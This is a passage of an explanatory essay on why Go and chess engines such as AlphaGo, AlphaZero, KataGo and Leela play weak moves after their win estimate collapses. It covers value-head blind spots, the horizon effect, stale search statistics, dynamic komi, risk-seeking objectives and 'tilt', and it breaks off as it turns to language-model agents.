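To test whether unfamiliarity was the cause, the team let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other puzzles. When it trained on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the positions it hadn't trained on. But when it trained on a single Penrose position and was tested on a different one, it scored only 12%. The network could learn to judge these positions, but only from fairly similar examples. Since people designed the puzzles to trick computers, the results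 are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal games.

### Weak moves after the estimate has fallen

There is strong evidence that value heads can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar positions. Such errors explain why an estimate stays high and why it falls late, but they don't by themselves explain why an agent would play badly afterwards. Once the estimate is roughly right, the original error no longer misleads the agent about whether it is winning, so its moves should, if anything, improve.

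A defender of the view can reply that the positions after a collapse are unfamiliar too. The game reached them through moves that the agent's self-play rarely produces, and the strange shapes that caused the error may still be on the board. The value head could then correctly estimate a 20% chance of winning but rank the individual moves in the wrong order, and the choice of move depends on how they compare. AlphaZero's prediction of a loss in the Penrose position is a small example of this problem. Silver's description of delusions lasting tens of moves also fits, as does his recollection that AlphaGo "started to behave rather oddly" after its evaluation dropped sharply.

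The reply could explain why AlphaGo kept adding stones to the doomed group on the right, where the fighting had been complicated and its network's estimate of the group's chances may have remained wrong. It is less convincing for move 97, the wasted threat at C4, which was far from that fighting. Even a short search should have found Lee's answer. The value head's estimate for the whole board after the exchange might still have been wrong, but this is a less plausible explanation.

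KataGo's losses to the ring attack can't settle this question. By the time its estimate fell, KataGo usually couldn't have won even with perfect play. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure whether its later moves were worse than the alternatives.

A direct test would compare two sets of positions in which the agent has the same low estimate, one reached through a collapse and the other through a gradual decline. If unfamiliarity causes the weak moves, the agent should rank its options badly in the first set and reasonably well in the second. If it plays equally badly in both, the cause is how it handles losing positions in general. One AlphaZero agent passed even though its search had already corrected the value estimate, so a wrong evaluation can't explain at least some of the bad moves.

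## The view that the search itself chooses badly in lost positions

A search can choose badly in a losing position even without a blind spot. David Ormerod blamed AlphaGo's moves 87 to 101 on its search. The search may postpone the loss with pointless threats, keep using outdated scores, or fail to distinguish between moves that nearly always lose.

### Pushing the loss out of sight

The oldest of these explanations is the horizon effect, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in the 1970s. Chess programs of the time searched a fixed number of moves ahead and then scored the final positions with a formula. Berliner (1973) argued in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* that the cut-off and the formula together cause unpredictable errors. An event after the cut-off has no effect on the program's choice unless the formula can detect it in advance.

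Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* uses the same position and notes that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost. The program, playing White, looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and then checks whether any captures in the final position would change the result.

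The program first considers retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn to trap it, White plays any third move, and the capture check shows that Black wins the bishop. The program then considers pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and does well, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which uses up the three moves. Black can't capture the bishop immediately, so the program scores this line as saving the bishop and losing only a pawn. But Black can still advance the pawn that traps the bishop. The program misses this because the advance is now the fourth move, beyond the cut-off, and the capture check covers only captures.

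On its next turn the program faces the same threat with one pawn fewer. Berliner expected it to give up a rook for a bishop, because this gives up less material than losing a whole bishop and postpones that loss again. He had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, turning a clear advantage into a hopeless position. In a 1992 definition quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

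The program chooses each bad move by the same calculation it uses in every other position. It has no memory of the setback, although from outside its play looks like a breakdown after one.

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed cut-off, but it can similarly delay recognizing a loss. Baudiš (2011), in *MCTS with Information Sharing*, describes an example from his Go program Pachi, which scored positions with playouts. In a game from June 2011, Pachi played Black and wrongly counted a white group as dead. White could save the group by playing at one point, but in the playouts White usually chose a different point and lost the group.

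The search eventually found White's saving move after whichever black move it was examining. That black move's score then fell, so the search switched to another. The new move looked better because the search hadn't yet found the saving move after it, and the playouts there still killed the group. When the search found the saving move there too, it switched again. Baudiš writes that, in his experience, most losses by programs of this kind begin with a playout error that the search keeps avoiding. The misjudged positions build up until the opponent resolves them or there are no other moves left.

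A threat that the opponent must answer pushes the loss two moves deeper in the search, wherever on the board the threat is made. The horizon effect therefore explains AlphaGo's wasted threat at C4, which was far from the fighting, better than a blind spot does. It also fits the stones that AlphaGo added to its doomed group. Under the scoring that Go programs use, such a stone loses no points if the opponent answers it, but it wastes a turn if the opponent can ignore it.

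The horizon effect could also explain why AlphaGo later played well while still behind. Once a search can no longer postpone a loss, delaying moves stop looking attractive. However, this explanation implies that AlphaGo's search overestimated its chances after each of the bad moves. Checking this would require AlphaGo's unpublished search logs, or at least its value estimates after move 87.

### Old scores in the average

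A tree search can also find the refutation of a move and still play the move, because old scores keep its average high. Suppose move A has 10,000 visits inherited from the previous turn, with an average win probability of 0.70. The search then discovers a strong reply, and new visits to A average only 0.20. After n new visits, A's average is:

(7,000 + 0.2n) / (10,000 + n)

It takes 10,000 new visits to bring the average down to 0.45, and 40,000 to bring it down to 0.30.

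The choice of move can lag further behind, because the agent usually plays the move with the most visits. Suppose move B has hardly any visits but scores a steady 0.40. If we ignore the exploration bonus, the search keeps visiting A until A's average has also fallen to 0.40, which takes 15,000 new visits. A then has 25,000 visits, and B needs about as many to overtake it. The agent therefore needs roughly 40,000 new visits before it plays B, although every new result has favoured B. If time runs out before then, it plays A. Choosing by lower confidence bound instead of visit count would allow an earlier switch.

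In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues report a similar real case. They trained their own AlphaZero agent for Go, then trained a second program to beat it. The second program won with a trick much like the passing attack on KataGo. It waited until the board was almost full before both sides passed.

AlphaZero's policy head gave passing a very low prior, so its search didn't explore passing until the very end of the game. When it did, the value head returned 1.0, a certain win on a scale from 0 to 1. The search often ended before it could correct this estimate. In one instance it lowered the value of passing to 0.23, but AlphaZero passed anyway because the move had so many visits. If the early visits all scored 1 and the later ones all scored 0, 77% of the visits to that move had scored it as a loss.

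Under the usual selection rule, the search gives new visits to another move as soon as that move has a higher total. The value of passing could fall to 0.23 only if the alternatives looked no better for most of the search. Timbers and colleagues don't report the alternatives' scores, so AlphaZero may not have found a better move by the time it passed.

Old scores are also unlikely to cause a long run of bad moves, because the agent discards the ones from other branches when the opponent plays the refutation. They could easily spoil one move, and perhaps another if the opponent has a second surprise further down, but they can't explain bad play that lasts for 15 moves.

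### When nearly every playout is a loss

A different problem arises when the agent is so far behind that it loses almost every playout. Monte Carlo Go programs usually record only whether a playout was a win or a loss, not the margin. If the agent loses 99% of playouts after one move and 99.3% after another, it needs a great many playouts to tell which move is better, because the difference between the moves' true win rates is small compared with the random variation in playout results. Baudiš (2011), in the *ICGA Journal*, blames this low signal-to-noise ratio for the "unstable and unreasonable results" of tree search at an extreme advantage or disadvantage.

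A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that when the agent is on course to finish s points ahead, it wins a playout with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/5))

Now take two moves, one leading to a score of s and the other to s + 2, with win probabilities p₁ and p₂. After n playouts of each, the measured difference between them has a standard error, or typical random error, of:

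√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

If we want the true difference to be twice this size, which ranks the moves correctly about 98% of the time, we need:

n = 4[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Score after the worse move | Win rate, worse move | Win rate, better move | Playouts needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | about 200 |
| −7 | 19.8% | 26.9% | about 280 |
| −15 | 4.7% | 6.9% | about 930 |
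| −25 | 0.67% | 1.00% | about 6,200 |

The better move gains two points in every row, but the agent needs about 31 times as many playouts at −25 as at 0 to identify it. At −25, 200 playouts of each move would produce an average of 1.3 wins for the worse move and 2.0 for the better one, so the agent would often rank them the wrong way round.

*On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations* (Althöfer, 2008) demonstrated the effect in a simple race game. Each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. Moving two squares is always the obvious best first move. The program tried each option in a fixed number of random games and chose the one with more wins. Black always had six squares to cover, while White had between three and ten.

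With 16 random games per option, Black made the bad one-square move in 396 of 10,000 games when White had five squares to cover, which makes the race close. The count rose to 1,775 when White had only three squares to cover and Black was losing. It rose to 4,912, about what random choice would produce, when White had ten squares to cover and Black was winning easily. With 64 random games per option, the three counts fell to 0, 80 and 4,453. The program had no value network that could have caused these errors, so the results are good evidence that lopsided positions alone can cause bad moves. They also show that more random games per option can largely fix the problem when the disadvantage is moderate.

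Players noticed similar behaviour in full-strength Go programs. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs (2009–2011)*, an account of using such programs to analyse a famous Go problem, says their moves became more irrational the further behind they rated themselves. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee (2016), a strong amateur, reported that the program Crazy Stone started "playing insane moves" when it was only a few points behind and went on to lose by more than 100.

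Late in the game, even a deficit of a few points can be an extreme disadvantage, because little is still undecided when the playouts begin. If we replace the 5 in the formula with 1, a deficit of five points gives the same 0.67% chance of winning that a deficit of 25 gave before.

This mechanism does not explain AlphaGo's bad moves against Lee Sedol well. AlphaGo's value estimate probably stayed above the 20% resignation threshold for most of the game, and at 20% the model requires only about 40% more playouts than in an even position. AlphaGo also played better later, while still losing. If a weak signal had caused the bad moves, its play should have stayed bad or become worse as its chances declined.

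### A value network's errors

A value network gives the same output every time it evaluates the same position, so it removes the random variation between playouts. In principle, a single evaluation of each move could then distinguish 0.67% from 1.00%. But the network also makes errors, and if its outputs in such positions are typically wrong by one percentage point, the error is three times the difference the search needs to detect.

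More search reduces this error less reliably than more playouts reduce random noise. Evaluating the same position again gives the same wrong value. Averaging over many later positions reduces scattered errors, but not a mistake the network makes in all of them.

Training also does little to teach the network small differences in value between moves in lost positions. If a network gives both moves in the example their average value, it can't rank them. With the squared-error loss that AlphaGo's value network used, this mistake adds about 900 times as much to the loss when the score is 0 as when it is −25. With a logarithmic loss like KataGo's, the ratio is about 30.

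Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, describe how this could affect a program that, like the 2016 AlphaGo, averages a value network with playouts. Suppose the network was trained on games with a komi of 7.5, but the program is playing with a komi of 6.5. With best play, Black will finish seven points ahead on the board, which wins under a komi of 6.5 but would lose under 7.5, so the network rates all of Black's moves at nearly 0%. The program can still find the winning moves if its playouts use the correct komi and are accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero and its successors don't use playouts, so they can't correct for the network in this way.

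### Dynamic komi

Programmers restored the contrast between moves by changing the score that counts as a win. With dynamic komi, a losing program adds points to its own score during the search, so that about half its playouts become wins. In the example, adding 25 points moves the two options from the bottom row of the table to the top, and the playouts needed for each fall from 6,200 to 200. A program that is far ahead can subtract points in the same way. The actual score of the game doesn't change.

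Baudiš tested several versions in Pachi. The simplest was for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. It adjusted the komi by about seven points per handicap stone and reduced the adjustment steadily to zero by around move 200. A more flexible version watched the win rate during the search and moved the komi one point at a time to keep the rate between 45% and 50%. Baudiš limited any komi credit to the program to 30 points and removed it once the game was about 95% complete, so that the program could still resign.

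The flexible version won 54.2% (±3.4 points) of even games against Pachi without dynamic komi at 3.6 minutes per game, and 59.4% (±3.2 points) at 20 minutes. Another version, which adjusted the komi according to the average score of the playouts, won only 46%. Against GNU Go, an older program that doesn't rely on Monte Carlo search, the flexible version raised Pachi's win rate only from 27.3% to 29%, which is within the margin of error.

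If random noise was the problem, dynamic komi should have become less useful with longer thinking times, because more playouts reduce noise. The error margins are too wide to establish that the benefit grew, but there is no sign that it shrank. Dynamic komi may have helped partly by steering the search away from positions that the playouts systematically misjudged.

Handicap games more closely resemble play after a collapse, at least when the program gives the stones and so starts far behind. The flexible version helped Pachi in these games, but the fixed schedule helped only when Pachi received the stones.

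A standard value network can't use dynamic komi directly, because it predicts the winner for only one komi. Wu and colleagues built a multi-labelled network with 41 outputs, which give Black's chance of winning at every komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of one. The training games continued until every point on the board had an owner, so each game had an exact final margin. For example, if Black finished three points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win for every komi below three and a Black loss for every komi above three.

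During play, the program looks for the komi closest to the real one that brings its win rate to between 45% and 55%. It then shifts the komi part of the way from the real komi towards this value, and the adjustment gets smaller as the game goes on. Wu and colleagues tested this by having their program CGI give handicap stones to an earlier version of itself, in 250 games for each setting at one second per move.

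| Handicap stones given | Wins without dynamic komi | Wins with the multi-labelled method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% |

The differences at three and four stones are larger than chance would easily produce. Those at one and two stones are in the same direction but less certain. In even games, the win rate rose from 80.8% to 83.2%, well within the margin of error.

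However, the multi-labelled method wasn't clearly the best. Adjusting the komi by the average playout score had hurt Pachi in even games, but here it won 22.0% of games at four stones. A version of Pachi's successful one-point-at-a-time method won only 9.2%, apparently because it adjusted too slowly. How the komi is adjusted evidently matters a great deal, and a method that suits one program may not suit another.

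These experiments show that dynamic komi can help a program that starts far behind, but none of them measured how well a program plays after its value estimate suddenly falls. The opponents were also weaker than the programs giving them handicap stones, or at least likely to make mistakes. Against an opponent that makes no mistakes, choosing better among losing moves wouldn't change the result.

If a program uses dynamic komi to hold its win rate near 50%, that rate no longer indicates how likely it is to win. A collapse would instead appear as a sudden jump in the points it adds to its own score.

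Althöfer (2012), replying to the article by Baudiš, endorsed its diagnosis and added notes on the history of the name and on dynamic komi set by hand. The analyst of the Igo Hatsuyōron problem used this manual method in an analysis that took months, searching the same position several times with a different komi each time until the program rated the game as roughly balanced. Althöfer also announced a prize for handicap play. His web page *handicap 29 prize* offers 1,000 euros to encourage wins against the 1998 version of the program Many Faces of Go when it receives 29 handicap stones. The Go programmer Martin Müller won such a game by six points in a 1998 demonstration.

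### The objection that the program plays a false game

Go players had suggested dynamic komi for years before Baudiš tested it, but many programmers were sceptical because it deliberately makes the search inaccurate. *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, Stefan's post to a computer Go mailing list, gives the main objection, which is that the technique ignores the real goal of winning by at least half a point.

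In an invented example, a program is 25 points behind and credits itself with 25 points. A safe move always loses by 24 points. A risky attack wins outright 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. With the credit, the safe move counts as a certain win and the attack as a 10% chance of winning, so the program plays safe and gives up its only real chance to win.

Baudiš accepts that too large a credit makes the search's results less relevant to the actual game, and his 30-point limit reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. He also found that the search worked surprisingly well when the komi changed partway through, even though its averages then mixed results from different targets. He conjectures that search trees are generally resilient to such changes. This eases the concern about the averages, but not the objection that the program may be aiming for the wrong result.

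Stefan proposes a compromise that uses an adjusted komi only to break ties. The program first searches with the real komi and plays the best move if it is clearly better than the rest. Otherwise it searches again with an adjusted komi, considering only the moves that were nearly tied for best in the first search, and repeats this with larger adjustments until one move is clearly better. In the example, the first search would give the attack a 10% chance of winning and the safe move 0%, so the program would attack. Stefan gives no test results, and the repeated searches take more thinking time. The first search must also be accurate enough to keep the right moves, which is hardest when the real chances are close to zero. Another option is to reward the program for points as well as wins, so that losing moves differ in value without adjusting the komi.

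## The view that gambling when behind is what the agent was built to do

On a third view, some of the weak moves after a collapse follow from the agent's objective, whereas the explanations so far treat them as mistakes. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, and a loss by 50 points counted the same as a loss by half a point. An agent with that objective loses nothing by risking a heavier defeat, so when it is behind it should take chances that look bad to anyone counting points. This would also explain why its style changes so abruptly, since an agent that was avoiding risk starts to seek it when its estimate falls from 70% to 25%.

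Irpan argued for this view in his notes on game 4. After AlphaGo's value estimate fell, he wrote, its search favoured moves that would win if Lee answered wrongly. When Lee answered correctly, AlphaGo's position got worse, and its next search favoured another such move. Irpan wrote that this spiral had happened to weaker Monte Carlo programs before, and he trusted this explanation most.

He had seen a small version of it in his own research, when he tested a tree search on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent had two ways to complete a row of three, the program could block only one. It blocked neither and made two in a row elsewhere, because its best chance was that the opponent would miss both and give it another turn.

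Irpan thought a human in AlphaGo's place would have assumed that Lee wouldn't miss an obvious reply, and would have limited the damage and waited for an opportunity elsewhere. AlphaGo had no model of Lee, so the only opponent it could use to evaluate its moves was itself.

### Risk when behind, safety when ahead

Suppose the final score after a move roughly follows a normal distribution, with an average margin of μ points for the agent and a standard deviation of σ. The agent wins if the margin is above zero, which happens with probability:

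P(win) = Φ(μ/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In this invented example, the agent chooses between A and B when it is behind, and between C and D when it is ahead by the same amounts.

| Move | Average margin μ | Standard deviation σ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (behind) | −10 | 5 | 2.3% |
| B (behind) | −14 | 12 | 12.2% |
| C (ahead) | +10 | 5 | 97.7% |
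| D (ahead) | +14 | 12 | 87.8% |

An agent that maximises its average score plays A, which loses by four points less on average, while an agent that maximises its chance of winning plays B, which wins five times as often. The second agent would give up far more than four points of average margin for the extra spread, because a move with a standard deviation of 12 is more likely to win than A as long as its average margin is better than −24.

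This preference for a worse average with more spread is called variance-seeking, and it is correct in a game. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust analysed a coin game in which each head adds a point, each tail takes one away, and players choose how many of their coins to flip. The expected score is zero whatever they choose, but the best strategy is to gamble heavily when behind and stop flipping once the score reaches six. A player who follows it tends to win narrowly or lose badly.

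Strong human players do something similar. Wu notes that in many strategy games they look for complications when losing and simple options when winning.

Move B still loses 88% of the time, and usually by more than move A would have. Correct play from a bad position therefore often looks like several failed gambles in a row, and a single lost game is not enough evidence that the gambles were wrong. This argument holds only if a heavy loss is no worse than a narrow one, which is seldom true outside games.

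When the agent is ahead, the same rule makes it play C and give up four points on average for a safer win. The usual example is AlphaGo's move 167 in game 2, which commentators thought was a mistake because it gave up points. Irpan, apparently writing about this move, suggested that either the search had failed to detect that the move lowered AlphaGo's chances, or it had found that the move raised them by making the rest of the game less uncertain. He preferred the second explanation, which he called consolidation, because AlphaGo was winning and programs of its kind are strongest in the endgame.

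A third possibility is that the points made no detectable difference to AlphaGo's estimated win rate. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) point out in *SAI* that a win rate near 1, like one near 0, fails to separate good moves from bad ones. A slack move may then be a random choice among moves that all seem to win.

In 2019, Bill Spight wrote in the forum thread *Score mean versus probability* that nobody had proved that programs give up points to secure the win. He also objected to the win rate because it estimates the chance of beating a player who makes the same mistakes as the program, so a move that looks safe by that measure may not be safe against anyone else. However, he knew of no game in which giving up a few points in the endgame would have made a top program lose to human play.

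Slack play when ahead matters for collapses because it leaves the agent with fewer points in reserve. A poster in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that extra points are a buffer against blind spots, and might be worth more than the winning probability given up to get them. In the example above, suppose the agent has overestimated its margin by 12 points after both C and D. The true averages are then −2 and +2, so C, the move that looked safer, wins 34% of the time and D wins 57%.

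### A program trained on points

Go involves no chance, so an agent that played perfectly would win every winnable game by maximising its score. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) tests whether this holds for agents that can only approximate perfect play. The researchers trained a version of Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final score on a 9×9 board. They compared it with networks from SAI, a related program trained in the same way but with the ordinary win-or-lose target.

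The score-trained program learned to play reasonably, but it stopped improving about 1,500 Elo points below SAI. By the Elo formula, it would beat the strongest SAI network less than once in 5,000 games. A strong amateur who studied its style found that it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

The paper's theory starts from a game in which randomness replaces Go's complexity. In that game, a player who maximises the chance of winning treats uncertainty differently when ahead and when behind, and chooses actions with a higher score variance when losing. To apply this to Go, the paper proposes that a game without chance behaves like a random one when the players can only approximate it. A position that the agent can't evaluate confidently then corresponds to a high-variance gamble.

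The experiment is good evidence that training on score alone produces a weaker player, but it is less clear how much of that weakness comes from the agent's attitude to risk. The program's training stalled early, and a larger network didn't help, so it may be weaker because it learned less. Morandin and colleagues had warned that a score target could make training unstable, because a single point can change the winner.

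The result was the opposite in Carcassonne, a game in which players build a map from randomly drawn tiles. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a tree search for the game. One received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other received the difference in scores. With 400 simulations per move, the score version won 48 games to 2 when it played second and 45 to 4 when it played first.

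Maximising the chance of winning is the right aim, but an agent that can estimate that chance only crudely may win more often by trying to maximise points. The likely reason is noise, since a difference in points carries more information than a win or loss alone. An agent's estimates may well be crude after a collapse.

### SAI and the price of a point

SAI was an attempt to get the benefits of both. Its network outputs two numbers for each position instead of a single win rate, and the program combines them in this formula:

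P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, x is the number of bonus points the player receives, including komi, and β measures how certain the lead is. It follows that a player who is behind benefits from uncertainty. If the player is 10 points behind after komi, the chance of winning is 1.8% when β is 0.4 but 11.9% when β is 0.2. If the player is 10 points ahead, the chances are 98.2% and 88.1%, so the more certain position is better.

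To learn both numbers, SAI had to train on many different targets. Its developers started some training games from the middle of earlier ones and changed the komi so that the network rated the new game as even.

During play, SAI can score a move by averaging its win rate over a range of imaginary bonus points, which shift the target much as dynamic komi does. A setting called λ controls how far the range extends from the real score towards an even game. At λ = 0, SAI uses the real win rate. At λ = 1, the range extends to the bonus that would make the position even. At λ = 0.5, it extends half as far, measured in win rate, so if SAI has a 10% chance of winning, the range includes bonuses that raise that chance to as much as 30%. When SAI is ahead, the imaginary points count against it, so it favours moves that win by more.

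This makes it possible to measure how much slack moves improve the chance of winning. Morandin and colleagues took three strong networks and set λ to 0.5 only while the program was ahead. When the networks played White against themselves, their average winning margin rose from 8.9 points to 17.5, but their win rate fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. Some of the points that an ordinary program gives up therefore do seem to protect its lead. Against a much weaker network, the margin rose from 7.5 points to 17.7, but the win rate hardly changed, from 97.2% to 97.7%. Giving up those ten points had not helped the ordinary program win, which fits indifference better than consolidation.

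In another comparison, SAI and Leela Zero each won 20 sampled games against the same weak network, and two strong amateurs reviewed the games without knowing which program had played them. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The reviewers found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. But Leela Zero was the stronger player, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI at this point-seeking setting.

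The results from losing positions are the most relevant to collapses. The three strong networks played the weak one after giving it large handicaps on the 9×9 board. In one of the hardest settings, where the weak network started with two stones on the board, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of games when they used their real win rate. With λ at 0.5, those two won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third had started from a higher win rate and did not noticeably improve. In the less extreme settings the effect was inconsistent, and raising λ to 1 never helped further.

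These programs recovered more often when they acted as if they were not as far behind as they were. The team hoped this would keep the strong network playing solidly until the weak one made an error, which is close to what Irpan said a human would do. If the estimate of the real win rate had been accurate for this opponent, maximising it should have worked at least as well. The estimate was too low because it assumed an opponent as good as the program itself. It was also so close to zero that the search may have had trouble ranking moves, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems.

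### KataGo's small bonus for points

KataGo keeps the real win rate and adds a term for the score. Its search maximises the sum of two quantities. One is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other, for a final margin of x points, is:

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The constant c sets the weight of the score, and b is the width of the board. Wu set c to 0.5 at first and 0.4 later in training. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the final score its network predicts, so the term rewards final scores above that prediction.

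The arctangent flattens for large gains and losses. On a full board with c at 0.4, finishing 10 points better than expected is worth about 0.12, the same as six extra percentage points of winning probability. Finishing 100 points better is worth only about 0.35. The program therefore has a reason to pick up likely points but little reason to chase an enormous win.

The score term doesn't stop KataGo from gambling. If the network expects to lose by 10, move B from the earlier example has an advantage of about 0.20 on the win term and a disadvantage of about 0.04 on the score term, so KataGo would still play it. If neither move had any chance of winning, the score term would decide and KataGo would play A. The score term therefore gives the search a way to rank moves in a lost position. It also gives the network something to learn there, which is one reason Wu had KataGo play its training games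 to the end instead of resigning.

The size of such a bonus is hard to choose. In Gomoto's thread, a poster called dfan pointed out that a small bonus can be too small to stand out from the noise, while a large one could make a program risk a half-point win for the chance of winning by one and a half. Another poster, xela, gave an example of how an average score can mislead. A player wins by 50 points if an attack on a large group succeeds and loses by 2 if it fails. If the attack works one time in ten, the player is 3.2 points ahead on average but loses 90% of the games.

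### Chess without a queen

The value of a gamble depends on the opponent. The Leela Chess Zero project runs programs that play humans on Lichess and start the game without a knight, rook or queen. Leela would nearly always lose from such a position against a copy of itself, whatever it played, so ordinary self-play offers little guidance on how to continue.

The developers' first remedy was a setting called contempt, which sets how many rating points stronger than its opponent the program assumes it is. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the program played reasonably in tests even without a rook and a knight. The developers then trained a network on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a substantial gain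 in strength.

Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of the training games, explains the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. One side always plays without the piece and the other always plays like a human, so the network learns a different style for each colour. The search can then look for moves that humans are likely to miss. In an ordinary search, the imagined opponent gets stronger as visits accumulate, because the search finds better replies. Mcgowan describes preventing this by freezing the predicted human move probabilities on the opponent's turns.

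The resulting moves often look bad. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, which objectively worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that few people have experience with. An invented example shows why such moves can be right. Suppose a trade leads to a simple position that a copy of Leela would misplay once in 1,000 games and a human once in 20. Retreating leads to a messy position that the copy would misplay once in 2,000 games and a human once in five. Retreating makes a human four times as likely to go wrong, even though it halves the chance that the copy will.

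The developers are confident in the approach. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with an established blitz rating above 2500 to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela starts without its queen and the opponent starts without the queenside knight.

The method still relies on a model of an average opponent. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that Leela learned from a model of aggregated human play and suggests that it could improve by using its opponent's past games.

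### Were AlphaGo's bad moves gambles?

AlphaGo also faced a human, but it had no model of how humans make mistakes. This weakens Irpan's explanation that AlphaGo relied on errors so obvious that no human would make them. An agent that models its opponent as equally strong shouldn't rely on such errors either, because its policy network would give the obvious reply a high prior and its search would examine that reply almost immediately.

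Irpan's account could partly apply to the 2016 program, because its playouts used a much weaker policy for both sides. AlphaGo therefore evaluated moves partly against a simulated opponent that might miss an obvious answer. However, the immediate reply to a threat would have been in the search tree, where the stronger network guided the choice. Playouts could have made a gamble look better only if its refutation came several moves later. In that case, the explanation depends on a search error as well as on the objective.

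Some of AlphaGo's moves fit the gambling view better than others. Adding stones to the doomed group on the right could have been a gamble, since saving the group might have won the game and losing eight stones instead of four would only have made the defeat larger. The wasted threat at C4 fits badly. An agent that is behind benefits from uncertainty, but C4 lowered both the expected score and the spread of possible scores. It could have helped only if the opponent missed the obvious reply.

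AlphaGo probably wasn't far enough behind to justify wild moves, either. Its estimated chance of winning seems to have stayed above 20% for most of the game, so a gamble was worth taking only if it offered a better chance than that. A player who is 3 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the final margin, wins 31% of the time. To match this, a move that leaves the player 20 points behind on average would need a standard deviation of 40.

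The gambling view reasonably explains why AlphaGo played well later in game 4 while still behind. In a close endgame there may be no large gambles left, and the best way to win is to gain points one at a time, so an agent that maximises its winning chances would play normal, efficient moves. The view doesn't explain why AlphaGo gambled so badly earlier, when the deficit was small and plenty of the board was still open.

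If every move is certain to lose, the objective doesn't favor any of them. In a modern program, the visits then follow the policy head's priors, so the agent plays the move with the highest prior, which need not be nonsense. Morandin and colleagues suspect that this is how SAI wins from positions where its estimated win rate is too low to be useful. The policy head may be unreliable in lost positions, especially if the program resigned most of its lost training games. Even so, an indifferent agent should rarely make pointless threats, because they usually have low priors.

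*Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* offers a competing explanation for moves that look like gambles. If the value network is slightly uncertain whether a position is lost, the agent will choose moves after which the network fails to detect the loss over moves that improve the real chances but make the weakness easy to detect. The agent then seems to be betting on an opponent's error, when it is choosing the positions that its network misjudges most.

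Checking whether the value estimate is accurate can help distinguish gambles from mistakes. Suppose an agent plays a series of strange moves while estimating its chance of winning at 25%. If the moves are real gambles, it should win about a quarter of the games when it plays on from those positions against a copy of itself. If it wins only 5%, the moves were mistakes, and the agent's objective doesn't justify them.

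## Whether a setback can itself make an agent reason worse

The explanations so far involve the network, the search or the objective. Poker players use another explanation for people who bet recklessly after losing a big hand. They say the player is "on tilt", meaning that the loss itself has made the player worse. A program is on tilt only if it plays a position worse than it would have without the setback, so bad moves after a collapse aren't enough to show it.

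### A fresh start from the same position

Whether a setback itself makes a tree-search agent reason worse is easy to test. A tester can take a few hundred positions that a program reached just after its value estimate collapsed and have the program choose a move in each one twice, first with everything it carried over from the game and then from a fresh start. A much longer search can then estimate how much worse each choice is than the best move. The fresh start has to remove both the inherited search tree and the move history. The history also determines which ko recaptures are illegal, so the tester would have to replace it with a different sequence of moves that leads to the same board and the same restrictions.

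The test also needs a control, because an inherited search tree gives the agent extra visits, which normally help. The control could be positions where the agent's estimate is equally low but fell gradually. If a fresh start helps only after collapses, something the agent carried over is doing harm. If it makes no difference in either set of positions, the collapse isn't making the agent reason worse, even if its moves look bad.

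Nobody appears to have published this test, although KataGo's users could run it. The nearest published result concerns ordinary play. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) compares agents that kept part of their search tree between moves with an agent that built a new tree for each move, across 60 simple video games. The agent that built new trees won 30% of its games. Keeping part of the tree raised the win rate significantly at three of the six settings tested, including the one that gave old results full weight. Old results therefore help on average, but they could still hurt play in the few positions that follow a surprise.

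Because a tree-search agent carries so little over between moves, any harm a setback does to its reasoning should be brief. A fresh search might have helped the AlphaZero agent that passed because of outdated visits, but only for that move.

### Models that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent is built on a model that predicts how a text continues. The agent reads a record of its task so far, writes its next action, and adds the result to the record. Unlike Go programs, the agents discussed here don't choose actions by tree search and have no running value estimate that could collapse, so only their behaviour can be compared. But each failure stays in the context, the text the model reads before it acts again, so a setback can affect later decisions.

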